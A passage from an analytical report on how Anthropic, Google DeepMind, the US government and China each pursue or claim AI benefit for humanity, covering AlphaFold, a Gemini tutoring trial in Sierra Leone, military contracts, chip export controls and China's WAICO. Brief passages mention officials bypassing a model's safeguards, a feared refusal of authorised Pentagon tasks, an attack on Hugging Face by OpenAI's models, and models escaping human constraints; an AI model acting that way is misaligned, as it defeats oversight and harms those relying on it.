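A company can sincerely want a speed limit for everyone and still refuse to slow down alone. If Anthropic stopped for six months and its competitors didn't, it would lose customers and influence, and the world might be no safer. Stopping alone would be close to the costly choice that Kreps described. Evaluators can only observe and report on a company's progress, not slow it. The trust and the founders' share allow Anthropic to accept losses that ordinary shareholders might resist, but they can't protect it from competitors or reduce its $895 billion of commitments.

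Amodei wrote in November that Anthropic had taken several voluntary actions as first steps towards following his five principles, and that it hoped to formalise them over time. He had warned in September that some useful agreements between companies would be legally difficult without government support. He therefore needs Washington's help to get a binding limit on the whole industry, but the government's own AI plan is about winning a race.

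## Google: public goods from an ordinary shareholder company

Google's parent company, Alphabet, is a conventional corporation, so its directors can help humanity only as far as this also serves the stockholders. Google has no foundation like OpenAI's or trust like Anthropic's to hold it to a mission. Even so, its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, says it builds AI for the benefit of humanity, and it has given away some of the most useful scientific results that AI has produced.

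### The agreement behind the 2014 purchase

DeepMind's founders tried to protect their mission before they sold the company. Google bought the London laboratory in 2014 for $600 million, according to Analytics India Magazine's *Google Turns Down DeepMind’s Autonomy Bid*. In the year before the sale, the two companies signed an Ethics and Safety Review Agreement, according to an anonymous source quoted by 9to5Google. The agreement prevented Google from taking control of DeepMind's intellectual property unilaterally. It also gave an ethics board sole control of any AGI that DeepMind created, "whenever it may be created". Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder and chief executive, also made it a condition of the sale that Google would not use the technology for military purposes.

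On paper, this promise was stronger than anything in OpenAI's charter, because it took control of AGI away from the owner. But the companies never revealed who sat on the board, though all three founders were rumoured to be on it. The agreement was also a private contract between two companies, one of which soon owned the other. If Google had broken it, the people best placed to object would have been Google's own employees.

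DeepMind's founders evidently wanted more protection, and spent about two years asking Alphabet for greater independence. They argued that a body controlling such powerful technology should have the legal structure of a non-profit. A partial spin-out was another option. According to *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?* (Singh, 2021), Alphabet ended the talks in April 2021. An ethics board staffed mostly by Google executives was to review DeepMind's work instead. In 2023 Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI group, Google Brain, to compete better with ChatGPT.

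DeepMind had never been a charity, so no public official could challenge Alphabet's decision the way two attorneys general later challenged OpenAI's restructuring.

### AlphaFold and the weather models

DeepMind's best-known gift to the public is AlphaFold, a model that predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence. Knowing the shape helps researchers understand diseases and design drugs, and finding it by experiment often took a year or more. In 2021 DeepMind and EMBL-EBI, a European public research institute, opened a free database of AlphaFold's predictions. A year later DeepMind released predictions for more than 200 million proteins.

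By November 2025, more than 3 million researchers in over 190 countries had used the AlphaFold database, according to *AlphaFold* (Hassabis, Jumper and colleagues, 2025). More than 1 million of them were in low- and middle-income countries. That leaves about two-thirds in high-income countries, which have roughly a sixth of the world's people. On these figures, someone in a rich country is about ten times as likely to have used the database as someone elsewhere. Much of the gap presumably exists because rich countries employ more biologists, and a free database can't change that.

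Hassabis and colleagues don't break the figures down by country. Middle-income countries include India and, in 2025, China, so very few of the million users could be in the poorest countries. Still, free access can help people who probably wouldn't have used a paid product. Two Turkish undergraduates, Alper and Taner Karagöl, taught themselves structural biology from AlphaFold's online tutorials and have published 15 research papers.

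The database also seems to have made scientists more productive. An independent analysis by the Innovation Growth Lab suggests that researchers who use AlphaFold 2 submit over 40% more new experimental protein structures. Clinical articles are twice as likely to cite research linked to AlphaFold 2 as typical work in structural biology. This may be partly because stronger research groups adopted AlphaFold sooner. Patients benefit only once somebody turns a protein structure into a treatment they can get, which usually involves a drug company with a patent.

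Alphabet founded a drug company, Isomorphic Labs, in 2021 to build on AlphaFold. Isomorphic and DeepMind developed AlphaFold 3 together. It is more commercially valuable than earlier versions because it also predicts how proteins interact with the small molecules that make up most drugs. DeepMind offers it free through a server, but only to non-commercial researchers, so a start-up that hopes to sell a medicine cannot use the server. Hassabis and colleagues say AlphaFold 3 has helped thousands of people.

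DeepMind has been similarly open with some of its weather models. It published the code and trained parameters of GraphCast and GenCast, so a national weather service with suitable computers can run its own copy. These models learned from decades of weather records that public agencies compiled, and AlphaFold learned from protein structures that scientists deposited in a public archive. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh's argument from shared contributions therefore applies unusually well to both the weather models and AlphaFold. It implies that Google's releases partly met an obligation to the people whose work it had used.

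### The tutor trial in Sierra Leone

Counting users doesn't show whether people are better off. *Teaching with Gemini* (Google's LearnLM Team and Fab AI, 2026) measured what pupils in Sierra Leone learned from Guided Learning, a mode of the Gemini chatbot that mostly asks questions and seldom gives the solution. Fab AI, an education organisation, led the evaluation.

The trial covered 1,763 pupils aged 13 or older in 48 mathematics classes at 12 government-supported schools in Port Loko District. Within each school and grade, the researchers randomly assigned half the classes to use Gemini, while the other half kept their usual lessons. All the teachers received the same one-day training before they knew which classes would use Gemini, so the training can't explain a difference between the groups.

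The researchers asked teachers to use Gemini in two of their four weekly mathematics lessons for eight weeks in late 2025, a total of 12 hours. In these lessons, the teacher introduced the topic, pupils worked in pairs on a shared tablet or computer, and the class then discussed what they had learned. An outside firm, Oxford MeasurEd, set the tests and scored them without knowing which pupils had used Gemini.

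The main analysis covers the 1,423 pupils who took both the first and the last test. After adjusting for starting scores, pupils in the Gemini classes finished 0.26 standard deviations ahead, enough to move a pupil from the middle of the group to the 60th percentile. The researchers equate this eight-week gain to 1.2 to 1.7 years of typical progress in low- and middle-income countries, which implies that a typical year there adds only about 0.15 to 0.2 standard deviations.

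The estimate is also imprecise. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.03 to 0.49, so the true gain could be trivial or very large. The Gemini classes started slightly behind, and without adjusting for this, the gain is 0.22 and not statistically significant.

The average hides big differences between pupils. The table combines the trial's estimates to show the gain for each group.

| Pupils | Estimated gain (standard deviations) |
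|---|---|
| All pupils | 0.26 |
| One standard deviation above average at the start | 0.45 |
| One standard deviation below average at the start | 0.06 |
| Grade 8 | 0.35 |
| Grade 7 | −0.08 |

Pupils who were already good at mathematics gained most, and those who started well behind gained very little. The researchers say that new classroom technology often widens such gaps, and that they want to narrow them. They report only in an appendix that the whole gain came from grade 8, while grade 7 pupils did slightly worse with Gemini than without it. Only 16 of the classes were in grade 7, so that result may not hold up elsewhere. The differences by grade and by starting level could also overlap if the older pupils began with higher scores. The effect did not differ significantly between girls and boys.

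About 69% of the pupils in the Gemini classes reached the full 12 hours, which surprised the researchers because voluntary take-up of new educational tools is often around 5%. But each school had a field monitor to charge the devices and fix technical problems, and Google's charitable arm and the Gates Foundation supported the work. The other classes had no tablets and no structured work in pairs with a chatbot, so the trial can't separate Gemini's contribution from that of the whole package. *Teaching with Gemini* calls the teachers' work just as essential as the software.

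This is still better evidence of benefit outside the leading states than most AI companies can offer. It shows that a commercial model can help pupils in a very poor country when somebody pays for the devices and support, but that the pupils with the greatest need may gain least.

### The pledge on weapons

Google has been less consistent about what it won't do. In 2018 it was helping the Pentagon analyse drone footage under Project Maven. Thousands of employees signed a petition against the work in April, and dozens resigned in May, as Kelleher (2018) reported in *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence*.

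In June 2018 Google published its AI principles. It promised not to design or deploy AI for weapons, or for surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms". It said it would still work with armed forces in areas such as cybersecurity, training, and search and rescue. Google called the principles "concrete standards that will actively govern our research and product development", but reserved the right to adapt its approach as it learned.

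The pledges on weapons and surveillance lasted less than seven years. Google removed them in February 2025, a few weeks after its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, attended President Trump's inauguration, as Fortune (2025) reported. Hassabis and James Manyika gave the company's reasons in Google's *Responsible AI*. They pointed to a global competition for AI leadership and wrote that "democracies should lead in AI development". They said companies and governments that share democratic values should work together on AI that "protects people, promotes global growth, and supports national security".

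The same post promises safeguards "for the benefit of the world", so Google now names both benefit to the world and the democracies' national security as aims. Hassabis and Manyika don't say which should prevail if the two conflict. Google has replaced its list of forbidden uses with promises to respect widely accepted principles of international law and human rights, and to assess whether the benefits of specific work "substantially outweigh potential risks", an assessment Google makes itself. Senator Markey's office (2025) objected in a letter to Pichai two weeks later that the change raised "more questions than answers".

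Dropping a ban on weapons work doesn't prove that a company has stopped trying to benefit humanity, because someone who believes that democracies need strong defences could think the new policy does more good. But Google removed a "concrete standard" by editing a web page, and it could end a commitment to free access the same way. It has also made far fewer specific promises about access.

### The Pentagon contract

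In April 2026 Google announced that it would supply AI to the Pentagon for classified work, according to Biddle's *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (2026). The Department of War, as the Defense Department now calls itself, named Google and seven other companies in an announcement on 1 May, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026).

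The contract lets the military use Google's models for any lawful government purpose. It rules out domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight and control, as 王 (2026) reported in *我为自己的工作感到羞耻*, a Chinese account of a BBC investigation. Because the surveillance limit is only domestic, it protects people in the United States but leaves foreigners to rely on American law, whereas the 2018 pledge on surveillance protected people everywhere.

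Andreas Kirsch, a researcher who left DeepMind in October 2026, told the BBC that Google seemed to have no right to veto the Pentagon's uses of its AI and little knowledge of what they were. Google replied that it reviews all public-sector contracts in the same way and applies its AI principles to them. In *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, Turner describes trying to stop the deal from inside the company. By his account, senior managers insisted that Google wouldn't give in to the Pentagon, nobody evaluated the written limits he had proposed, and Google then quietly signed. He says Hassabis maintained that the company's principles "haven't changed".

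Hassabis has a point if he means the current principles, which never ruled out such a contract. Even the 2018 version might have allowed it, because its ban covered weapons and other technologies whose "principal purpose or implementation" is to injure people, and Gemini is a general-purpose model. But the contract is hard to reconcile with the condition on military use that he set in 2014.

### Reputation, recruitment and scientific norms

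Google's directors could easily justify AlphaFold to stockholders. It won its creators a Nobel Prize in 2024, made a drug company possible and helped DeepMind recruit. Sofia Liguori, an engineer who joined DeepMind in 2023 to work on electricity grids, told Biddle that it had been "a dream company" because it was close to real science. The directors would find it much harder to justify a free release that meant giving up a large market, and the restrictions on AlphaFold 3 suggest the point at which they might stop releasing work freely.

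Google cannot easily take back the data and models it has already released. Researchers who have downloaded AlphaFold's predictions can keep using them, and a weather service can go on running its copy of GraphCast. The Gemini tutor, however, runs on Google's computers, so if Google started charging for it, Sierra Leone's education ministry would have to pay or stop using it.

People who think this picture too bleak can point out that Google is restrained by its scientists as well as by the law. It depends on people who want to publish and who care what their employer does, and it has given way to them before. After the protests of 2018, it let the Maven contract lapse and published its principles. In 2024, DeepMind described AlphaFold 3 in a journal without releasing the code. Many scientists complained, and six months later it released the code for academic use.

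Scientific norms also shaped the Sierra Leone trial. The researchers had registered their plan in advance, so they could not easily have left out the unflattering results for weaker pupils and for grade 7. They also had to explain that they had dropped a planned comparison of five areas of mathematics because the test had too few questions on each. But according to the AEA RCT Registry, the trial's data are not available to the public, so outsiders can't check the analysis.

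These pressures are real, but they appear to have weakened on defence work. *'Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass'* (Collins, 2026) reports that a Google director left over the Pentagon contracts in June 2026. Turner, Kirsch and Liguori also left, and the contract stayed in place. Google had less reason to fear that refusing staff demands would make it look worse than its rivals, because OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon were signing similar agreements. Liguori told the BBC that people at Google were afraid of retaliation, and that she was in principle barred for life from criticising the company. Google says it forbids retaliation and gives staff safe ways to raise concerns.

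This kind of pressure also favours the causes that AI researchers notice. Scientists complained within days about missing code because they needed it for their own work. If Google withdrew the tutor from Port Loko, schoolchildren would lose it, and the company neither employs them nor hopes to recruit them.

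## The United States government: AI leadership as a national goal

The pupils in Port Loko could also lose their tutor because of a decision in Washington. In June 2026 the US government barred every foreign national from using two of Anthropic's models, and the company switched the models off for all its customers. The government lifted the ban after 18 days, and foreign users had no say in imposing or lifting it.

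### Who the policy is for

In January 2025 President Trump ordered his officials to sustain "America's global AI dominance in order to promote human flourishing", as quoted in Brookings' *What to make of the Trump administration’s AI Action Plan* (2025). That wording did not specify whose flourishing he meant, but in the Action Plan of July 2025 the White House promised it to "the American people". The White House also called American workers central to its policy and predicted that AI would raise the standard of living "for all Americans". In his foreword to the plan, Trump asks for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance", which is more than competitiveness requires, because a country can lead with a rival close behind but can be unchallenged only if every other country is far behind.

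People abroad appear in the plan mainly as allies and customers. The White House wants to sell American AI, from chips to applications, to "all countries willing to join America's AI alliance", and warns that countries unable to buy it will turn to America's rivals. Trump signed an order that month to organise the sales. The order, the White House's *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack* (2025), says worldwide adoption should "strengthen relationships with our allies and secure our continued technological dominance". The accompanying fact sheet, the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes the Export of American AI Technologies* (2025), says the order supports the American AI industry.

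Like most executive orders, this one gives nobody a right they can enforce against the United States, so a country that wanted an export package and didn't get one could not sue under it.

Officials have kept the same priorities since. David Fogel of the Commerce Department described AI exports in July 2026 as "a race America has to win". Trump signed September's order renaming AI "super intelligence" hours after a lunch with nearly two dozen technology leaders about AI's risks, according to Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’* (2026). The order gave his science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*. The definition could matter more than the name if it determines which products later rules cover.

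This policy puts American citizens first and gives allies a place. The White House is open about that, and it has made few commitments to people abroad that it could break.

### Chips, permits, loans and contracts

American companies build the country's frontier models, so the government pursues AI leadership by changing what those companies may sell, what they can build and whom they work for. Its strongest tool is control over advanced chips. The Commerce Department announced new restrictions on 16 November 2026 and explained them in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026).

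A Chinese company that can't buy American chips may be able to rent time on them in another country's data centre. Under the new rule, an exporter needs a licence if it knows that a data centre will supply a significant amount of computing power to a company based in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. The embargo list includes China and more than 20 countries in total, according to Johnson (2026) in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*. The rule exempts systems that recommend products or posts, because officials don't think they pose the same threat.

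The rule also requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where officials see an unusually high risk that buyers will pass them on. More than 600 million people live in those five countries. Companies with headquarters in the United States are exempt if they meet certain reporting requirements. A Brazilian hospital group therefore needs a licence from Washington to buy its own chips, while an American cloud company that meets those requirements can install the same chips in São Paulo without one and rent them to the hospital. Brazilians can still use AI under this arrangement, but the American company controls the chips and collects the rent.

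The rule is looser for most other countries than the previous administration had planned. It formally repeals the AI Diffusion Rule, an unenforced regulation from January 2025 that would have required licences worldwide.

At home, the government mainly offers to help companies build faster. The Action Plan proposes exempting many data centres from detailed environmental review, opening federal land to them and connecting new power plants to the grid faster. Companies would have to keep foreign adversaries' technology out of the infrastructure, but these proposals don't require them to share what they earn from it.

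The government also has a programme to help companies export AI. To qualify, a group of companies originally had to offer a complete package of chips, data systems, models, security and applications, and name the countries it wanted to sell to. The government can support the chosen packages with loans, guarantees, equity investments and insurance against political risk. By July 2026 it had received 78 applications, three times as many as it expected, and officials worried that they had too few staff for the work, according to IANS's *US AI Export Program Sees 78 Applications in China Tech Race* (2026).

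In November the Commerce Department chose the first 33 groups, as Stan (2026) reported in *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia*. American diplomats will offer the groups' packages to foreign governments from a "menu", and the member companies will get faster export reviews. A second phase, which opened on 30 November, lets companies apply for help with a single deal. Stan also mentions reports that the government will name Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic "national champions", though what that would require of them is unclear.

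Ownership and defence contracts bring some companies even closer to the government. The government has stakes in Intel and IBM, and a public wealth fund could add stakes in AI developers. The Action Plan also recommends agreements that would give the Pentagon priority access to cloud companies' computing power in a national emergency. A foreign bank or hospital that rents computing power from the same companies might then have to wait for it.

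### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. It loosened its usual terms for national security work but still prohibited the use of Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, who runs the Pentagon, told officials to write "any lawful use" into AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept that term, and Anthropic refused two days later.

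Hegseth formally declared on 3 March that using Claude in the department's systems posed a "significant supply chain risk". Three days later the department's chief information officer ordered Claude removed within 180 days, according to *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), which recounts the court's opinion. The label also stops defence contractors from using Claude in their Pentagon work, so Anthropic loses more than the original contract.

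Anthropic sued in two courts because the department had relied on two legal designations, as Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) explains. It won in California, where a federal judge found in August that one designation was "unlawful retaliation", according to Kelley's *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* (2026). The judge concluded that the Pentagon had punished the company for criticising the department's views on how to use AI.

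The federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation on 25 September by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" Anthropic might design Claude to refuse tasks the Pentagon considered authorised and necessary, as Huamani (2026) reported in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*. Anthropic said it might seek further review. Unless a higher court intervenes, the Pentagon can keep excluding Claude under that designation.

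Hegseth had a serious argument. Americans can't vote out Anthropic's founders as they can a government that misuses its weapons, and a supplier with a veto might use it in the middle of an operation. But the Pentagon could have dealt with that risk by ending the contract and buying from someone else. It soon had plenty of other suppliers, including Google.

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic looks stranger given that Google's contract has limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons close to those Anthropic wanted. The main difference may be that Google apparently has no veto. If so, the Pentagon objected less to the limits than to letting a company enforce them.

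Anthropic's limit on surveillance, like Google's, would have protected only people in America. The limit on weapons mattered more to people abroad, because they are the most likely targets of American autonomous weapons.

The refusal also shows that a company can put a principle ahead of a government's wishes when it can afford to. In the third quarter of 2026, $200 million was slightly more than one day of Anthropic's revenue. A small company that depended on defence contracts would have found it much harder to refuse.

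### The ban on foreign users

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Three days later the government suspended access for all foreign nationals, wherever they lived. The order covered Anthropic's foreign employees, and the company said it could comply only by disabling both models for everyone, according to Xinhua's *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models* (2026).

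Officials had reportedly found ways to bypass the models' safeguards, according to *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks* (Chow, 2026). A senior official blamed the export controls on the company's "recklessness" in responding to the government's concerns, according to *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026). Brian Egan, a former legal adviser at the State Department and National Security Council, discussed the "unprecedented" controls in *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026).

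The government restored access in stages. By 27 June, it was deciding which companies could use Anthropic's new models, and OpenAI had agreed to let the government screen users of a new OpenAI model, according to *Trump administration partially lifts export ban on Anthropic's most advanced AI model* (Ruwitch and Simon, 2026). The Commerce Department removed the remaining controls on 30 June after a review, according to *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Miller, 2026).

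The security case for the ban may have been sound. If criminals could get past the safeguards of a model that is good at hacking, a short ban would protect a hospital in Manila as well as one in Ohio. But nationality is a poor guide to who will misuse a model. An American criminal could have exploited the same weakness, and nearly all the foreign users were presumably harmless. It would have made more sense to close the models to everyone until Anthropic had fixed the problem, which is more or less what happened, though unintentionally.

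A foreign government that depends on an American model can lose access to it within days, however reliable the company is. A health ministry, for example, may reasonably decide to build its clinics' software on such a model anyway, but it would be wise to keep a second supplier.

### Whether an American lead helps everyone

The White House has not argued in detail that American leadership in AI is good for the whole world. One can construct the argument from its documents and from the case Amodei and OpenAI make for democracies to lead in AI. It has four premises: American discoveries spread to other countries, American companies sell useful services abroad, American power keeps other countries safe, and American AI reflects better values.

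Discoveries spread across borders. The Action Plan expects AI to produce new drugs, materials and sources of energy, and a malaria drug designed in Boston could save a child in Malawi if the clinic there can afford it. It matters that the discovery was American only if the drug would otherwise have arrived later or not at all. American companies have more computing power than anyone else, so holding them back could well delay some discoveries, but keeping chips from researchers elsewhere could delay others. The spread of discoveries is therefore a much better argument for fast American research than for American dominance.

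Exports also benefit the countries that buy them. Federal loans could help a country buy an AI system it couldn't otherwise afford, and the packages may include tools for schools, clinics and farms. It is uncertain how much the programme adds. Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026), in *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, warn against using it to approve deals that companies would pursue anyway. Such deals would give foreign buyers little that the market wasn't already offering.

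Customers' gains also depend on competition. Users of the translation app lost five-sixths of their surplus when its only competitor closed. American policy aims to reduce the world's dependence on AI from adversaries, and if it succeeded completely, every foreign buyer would lose its Chinese alternative. The 33 export groups can compete with one another, which would limit price increases, but this competition wouldn't protect buyers from an order from Washington that applied to all the groups.

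Security is the most persuasive reason for some export controls. The Bureau of Industry and Security is worried about AI that helps an army develop weapons of mass destruction or a spy agency break into computers. Other countries also have an interest in stopping that, even if they never buy an American chip. But the same chips that could train a cyberweapon could also train a model to diagnose tuberculosis, so a rule meant to prevent the harmful use will often block the beneficial one too. The bureau tries to reduce this problem by reviewing licence applications case by case and exempting some commercial uses.

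The controls also put pressure on third countries. If a government tolerates evasion, the United States may restrict imports from it or make chips harder for it to buy. By Nagel's reasoning, a Malaysian data centre owner who needs an American licence to rent computing power to a Chinese customer can demand a justification. The department gave reasons for the rule, but asked for comments only after putting it into effect.

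The argument from values is the weakest, at least as the government has applied it, because American policy doesn't consistently favour countries that share democratic values. The week after the government restricted chips for Brazil, a democracy, the Commerce Department agreed to authorise up to 300,000 advanced chips through 2028 for Qatar, a monarchy, according to its *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026). That would be about one chip for every ten residents of Qatar, whose population is about one-seventieth of Brazil's. The argument is stronger when applied to the models themselves, since many people would, with good reason, rather ask an American model than a Chinese one about the Tiananmen Square massacre.

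There are respectable reasons for treating Brazil and Qatar differently, but they concern control over the chips and have little to do with democracy. A licence requirement isn't a ban. Officials think chips are more likely to be diverted in Brazil, and Qatar has accepted rules on physical security, remote access and checking customers' identities.

The Qatar deal also shows how much a country can gain from an offer of access, and which countries can accept one. American companies will operate the data centres that hold up to 200,000 of the chips, and Qatar's national AI company will get no more than 100,000. The deal followed an economic partnership worth at least $1.2 trillion, which includes Qatari investment in the United States. Malawi could be just as willing to join America's alliance but have nothing comparable to offer. The alliance would come much closer to benefiting people broadly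 if it admitted poor countries on terms they could afford, and the government already has the loans and technical assistance to try this.

### Talks with China and a new Congress

In September 2026 the United States and its main rival, China, announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents, according to Axios. Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said afterwards that they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, as Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). According to the Chinese account, both countries should keep AI "always under human control".

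Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, went further and said the leaders had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America found no such agreement in the written statements released after the talks. Without a written text, neither country can easily hold the other to any such agreement.

Even a firm agreement of this kind would mainly protect people from harm. Countries that might otherwise suffer from an accident or a war would benefit greatly without joining anyone's alliance, but the agreement wouldn't give them any chips, medicines or income. The Commerce Department tightened its chip rules in the same month as the Shenzhen talks, so the two governments seem to be trying to cooperate on the worst dangers while still competing on everything else.

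The November 2026 elections may change American policy more than the talks do. Democrats won both houses of Congress and will take control in January 2027. The law firm WilmerHale expects hearings and subpoenas on AI. Transformer judged that strong AI legislation had become much more likely, though Trump would still have to sign it or Congress override his veto.

Candidates campaigned on lost jobs, electricity bills and children's use of chatbots. A Congress that responds to those worries could make AI safer and share its gains more widely among Americans. Safety rules might also help foreign users of the same models. But poorer countries' access to AI was not a main issue, and a new majority has no obvious electoral reason to take it up.

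### What voters have paid for before

A government that answers to its own voters can still do a great deal for people in other countries. In 2003 President George W. Bush launched PEPFAR, a programme to treat and prevent HIV, mostly in Africa. The US government credits it with saving more than 25 million lives. It has cost roughly $5 billion a year, or about $15 per American. Both parties supported it for most of its history, even though its patients could not vote in American elections. Many supporters simply thought it was right, and some thought it would also improve America's security and reputation.

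PEPFAR's weakness is that a later government can stop paying for it. When the Trump administration froze foreign aid in January 2025, HIV clinics in several countries had to interrupt their work, even though officials soon made exceptions for treatment. The patients could only appeal to Americans.

The Global Positioning System (GPS) has lasted better. The American military built it for its own use. After a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner that had strayed off course in 1983, President Reagan promised to make GPS available to civilians everywhere. The military kept the civilian signal deliberately inaccurate until 2000, when President Clinton ended the practice. American law now requires the Defense Department to provide the civilian service worldwide without charging users directly.

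GPS was easy to give away in some ways, because the military needed the satellites anyway and each additional user costs it nothing. Every question to an AI model uses computing power that someone has to pay for, so the budget for free AI for the world would be closer to PEPFAR's. An open-weight model is more like GPS, because the developer pays to train it once and users pay to run their own copies. It would also remain available after an order like the one in June, since nobody could switch off the copies people had already downloaded.

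The Action Plan supports American open-weight models, partly because they would have "geostrategic value" if the world adopted them as standards. That motive needn't make the models less useful to a clinic in Malawi, just as GPS is useful to taxi drivers despite its military origins. But the White House leaves the decision to release a model to its developer, and the most capable American models are still closed.

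## China: open-weight models and the offer of AI for all countries

The most capable open-weight models come from China. By September 2026, three Chinese companies, Moonshot AI, DeepSeek and Zhipu AI, had published the full weights of their leading models. The *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, calls AI "an international public good that benefits humanity." The Chinese government also wants the country to have a strong AI industry that is controlled by the Communist Party and doesn't need American chips.

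### What China has promised other countries

China released the 13-point plan at a conference in Shanghai in July 2025. It names a wider group of beneficiaries than the American plan of the same month, and singles out the Global South, meaning the poorer countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America, for help in "truly accessing and utilizing AI". The help could include joint laboratories, training, shared data sets and international open-source communities. But nearly every commitment begins with "we need to" or "we encourage", and the plan includes no funding amounts or deadlines. It calls for the open flow of only "non-sensitive" technology and does not define the term.

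China's president made more specific promises a year later. In *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony*, Xi (2026) offered developing countries 5,000 places on AI training courses and seminars over five years, or about eight a year for each of some 130 countries. He also promised AI centres with six regional groups, including the African Union, and an AI weather-warning system for 30 countries. The weather system could help far more people than the training, because one working system can warn a whole population about a flood. Xi didn't announce a budget for any of these promises.

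On the same day, Chinese government departments issued a collection of ten case studies of earlier projects and an action plan covering eight areas, including access to computing power, according to China Daily's *China to step up global cooperation on AI* (2026). Trivium China's *New Action Plan details China’s Global South AI push* (2026) calls the plan the "to-do list" of the new World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO).

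WAICO is China's most ambitious proposal. Its founding agreement commits it to developing AI "for the benefit of all humanity", according to *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026). It is based in Shanghai and is independent of the United Nations (Caixin Global, 2026). Twenty-nine countries signed on 16 July 2026, including Russia, Cuba and Brazil, along with 10 African and 12 Asian countries (The Next Web, *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization*, 2026). Chinese state television reported that eight more, including Iran, Vietnam and Tanzania, had signed by the end of the month.

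By November WAICO had 38 founding members but was not yet fully running, so it has had little time to deliver anything. China's legislature was the first to ratify the agreement, on 6 November. Three days later a foreign ministry spokesman told Xinhua's Chinese service that China would keep working to get the organisation into operation.

Joining commits a government to very little. According to state television's account of WAICO's priorities, membership will not put "unnecessary" limits on a country's AI development or stop it from working with others. That makes WAICO attractive, but officials have not described any duty on China to supply models, money or computing power. If the training places never appeared, Tanzania could probably do little more than complain at a meeting.

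Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China notes in DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference* that China's earlier attempts to set up technology governance bodies have not been very successful. She thinks this one has a better chance, because developing countries can't afford the best American models and don't want to follow rules they had no part in making. She said in July that she wanted to see a broader range of countries sign up before she was convinced.

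China has delivered more on technical standards. A Chinese regulator said in November that the country had led the development of 78 international AI standards, 29 of them general and 49 for particular uses such as smart cities and manufacturing. Xinhua's *China leads development of 78 international standards on AI* (2026) describes this as turning China's industrial practices into "global public goods". A common standard can make equipment cheaper for everyone, but if it follows Chinese practice, Chinese suppliers already meet it and their competitors may have to redesign their products.

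### Industry, self-reliance and party control

China's core AI industries were worth over 1.2 trillion yuan, about $175 billion, in 2025, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). The government's five-year plan to 2030 prioritizes AI, and Huawei used the Shanghai conference to show its own large computing system, as Fortune (2026) reported. American chip controls make such systems more valuable to Beijing.

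Party control is the Chinese aim that is hardest to reconcile with AI for everyone. Since 2023 China has required generative AI services for its public to uphold "core socialist values". Chinese officials often say that AI must be "controllable". Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies told DigiChina that this can refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. In his July speech Xi used the phrase "loss of control", which Arcesati believed was his first known reference to that risk from AI in particular.

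The Communist Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, went much further in November. Qing Yuan's *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* (2026), an essay on the challenges of governing AI, warns that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that during an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, it could develop unintended goals and even threaten human survival. According to LessWrong's *Trump on superintelligence* (2026), Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet.

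The warning may be sincere, but it also helps China in its rivalry with the United States. The essay accuses unnamed countries of splitting the world's AI supply chain with export controls and of forming small clubs that exclude the Global South. An earlier article on the journal's website, Zhong Yan's *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* (2026), presented the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models as an example of what happens when a country lets the market lead and neglects safety.

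Binding rules would be better evidence that the concern is serious. Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) reports that in November 2026 China's economic planning agency promised to speed up work on a comprehensive AI law, which the country still lacks. AiSeek's *China prepares AI safety rules spanning development to deployment* (2026) reports that officials are also preparing safety standards for every stage from development to use and plan to monitor AI's effects on jobs. The reports give no date for the standards.

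Strict rules could make Chinese models safer for users everywhere. They could also stop companies from releasing the weights of the most powerful models, because a company can't recall weights after people have downloaded them.

### How open weights spread benefits

The three Chinese companies charge no licence fee for their models' weights (trained parameters) if users follow the licence terms, as Zhou Li (2026) explains in *从技术变革到全球治理*, a Chinese commentary on the state of AI. Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, ranked fourth of 189 models in tests by the independent firm Artificial Analysis.

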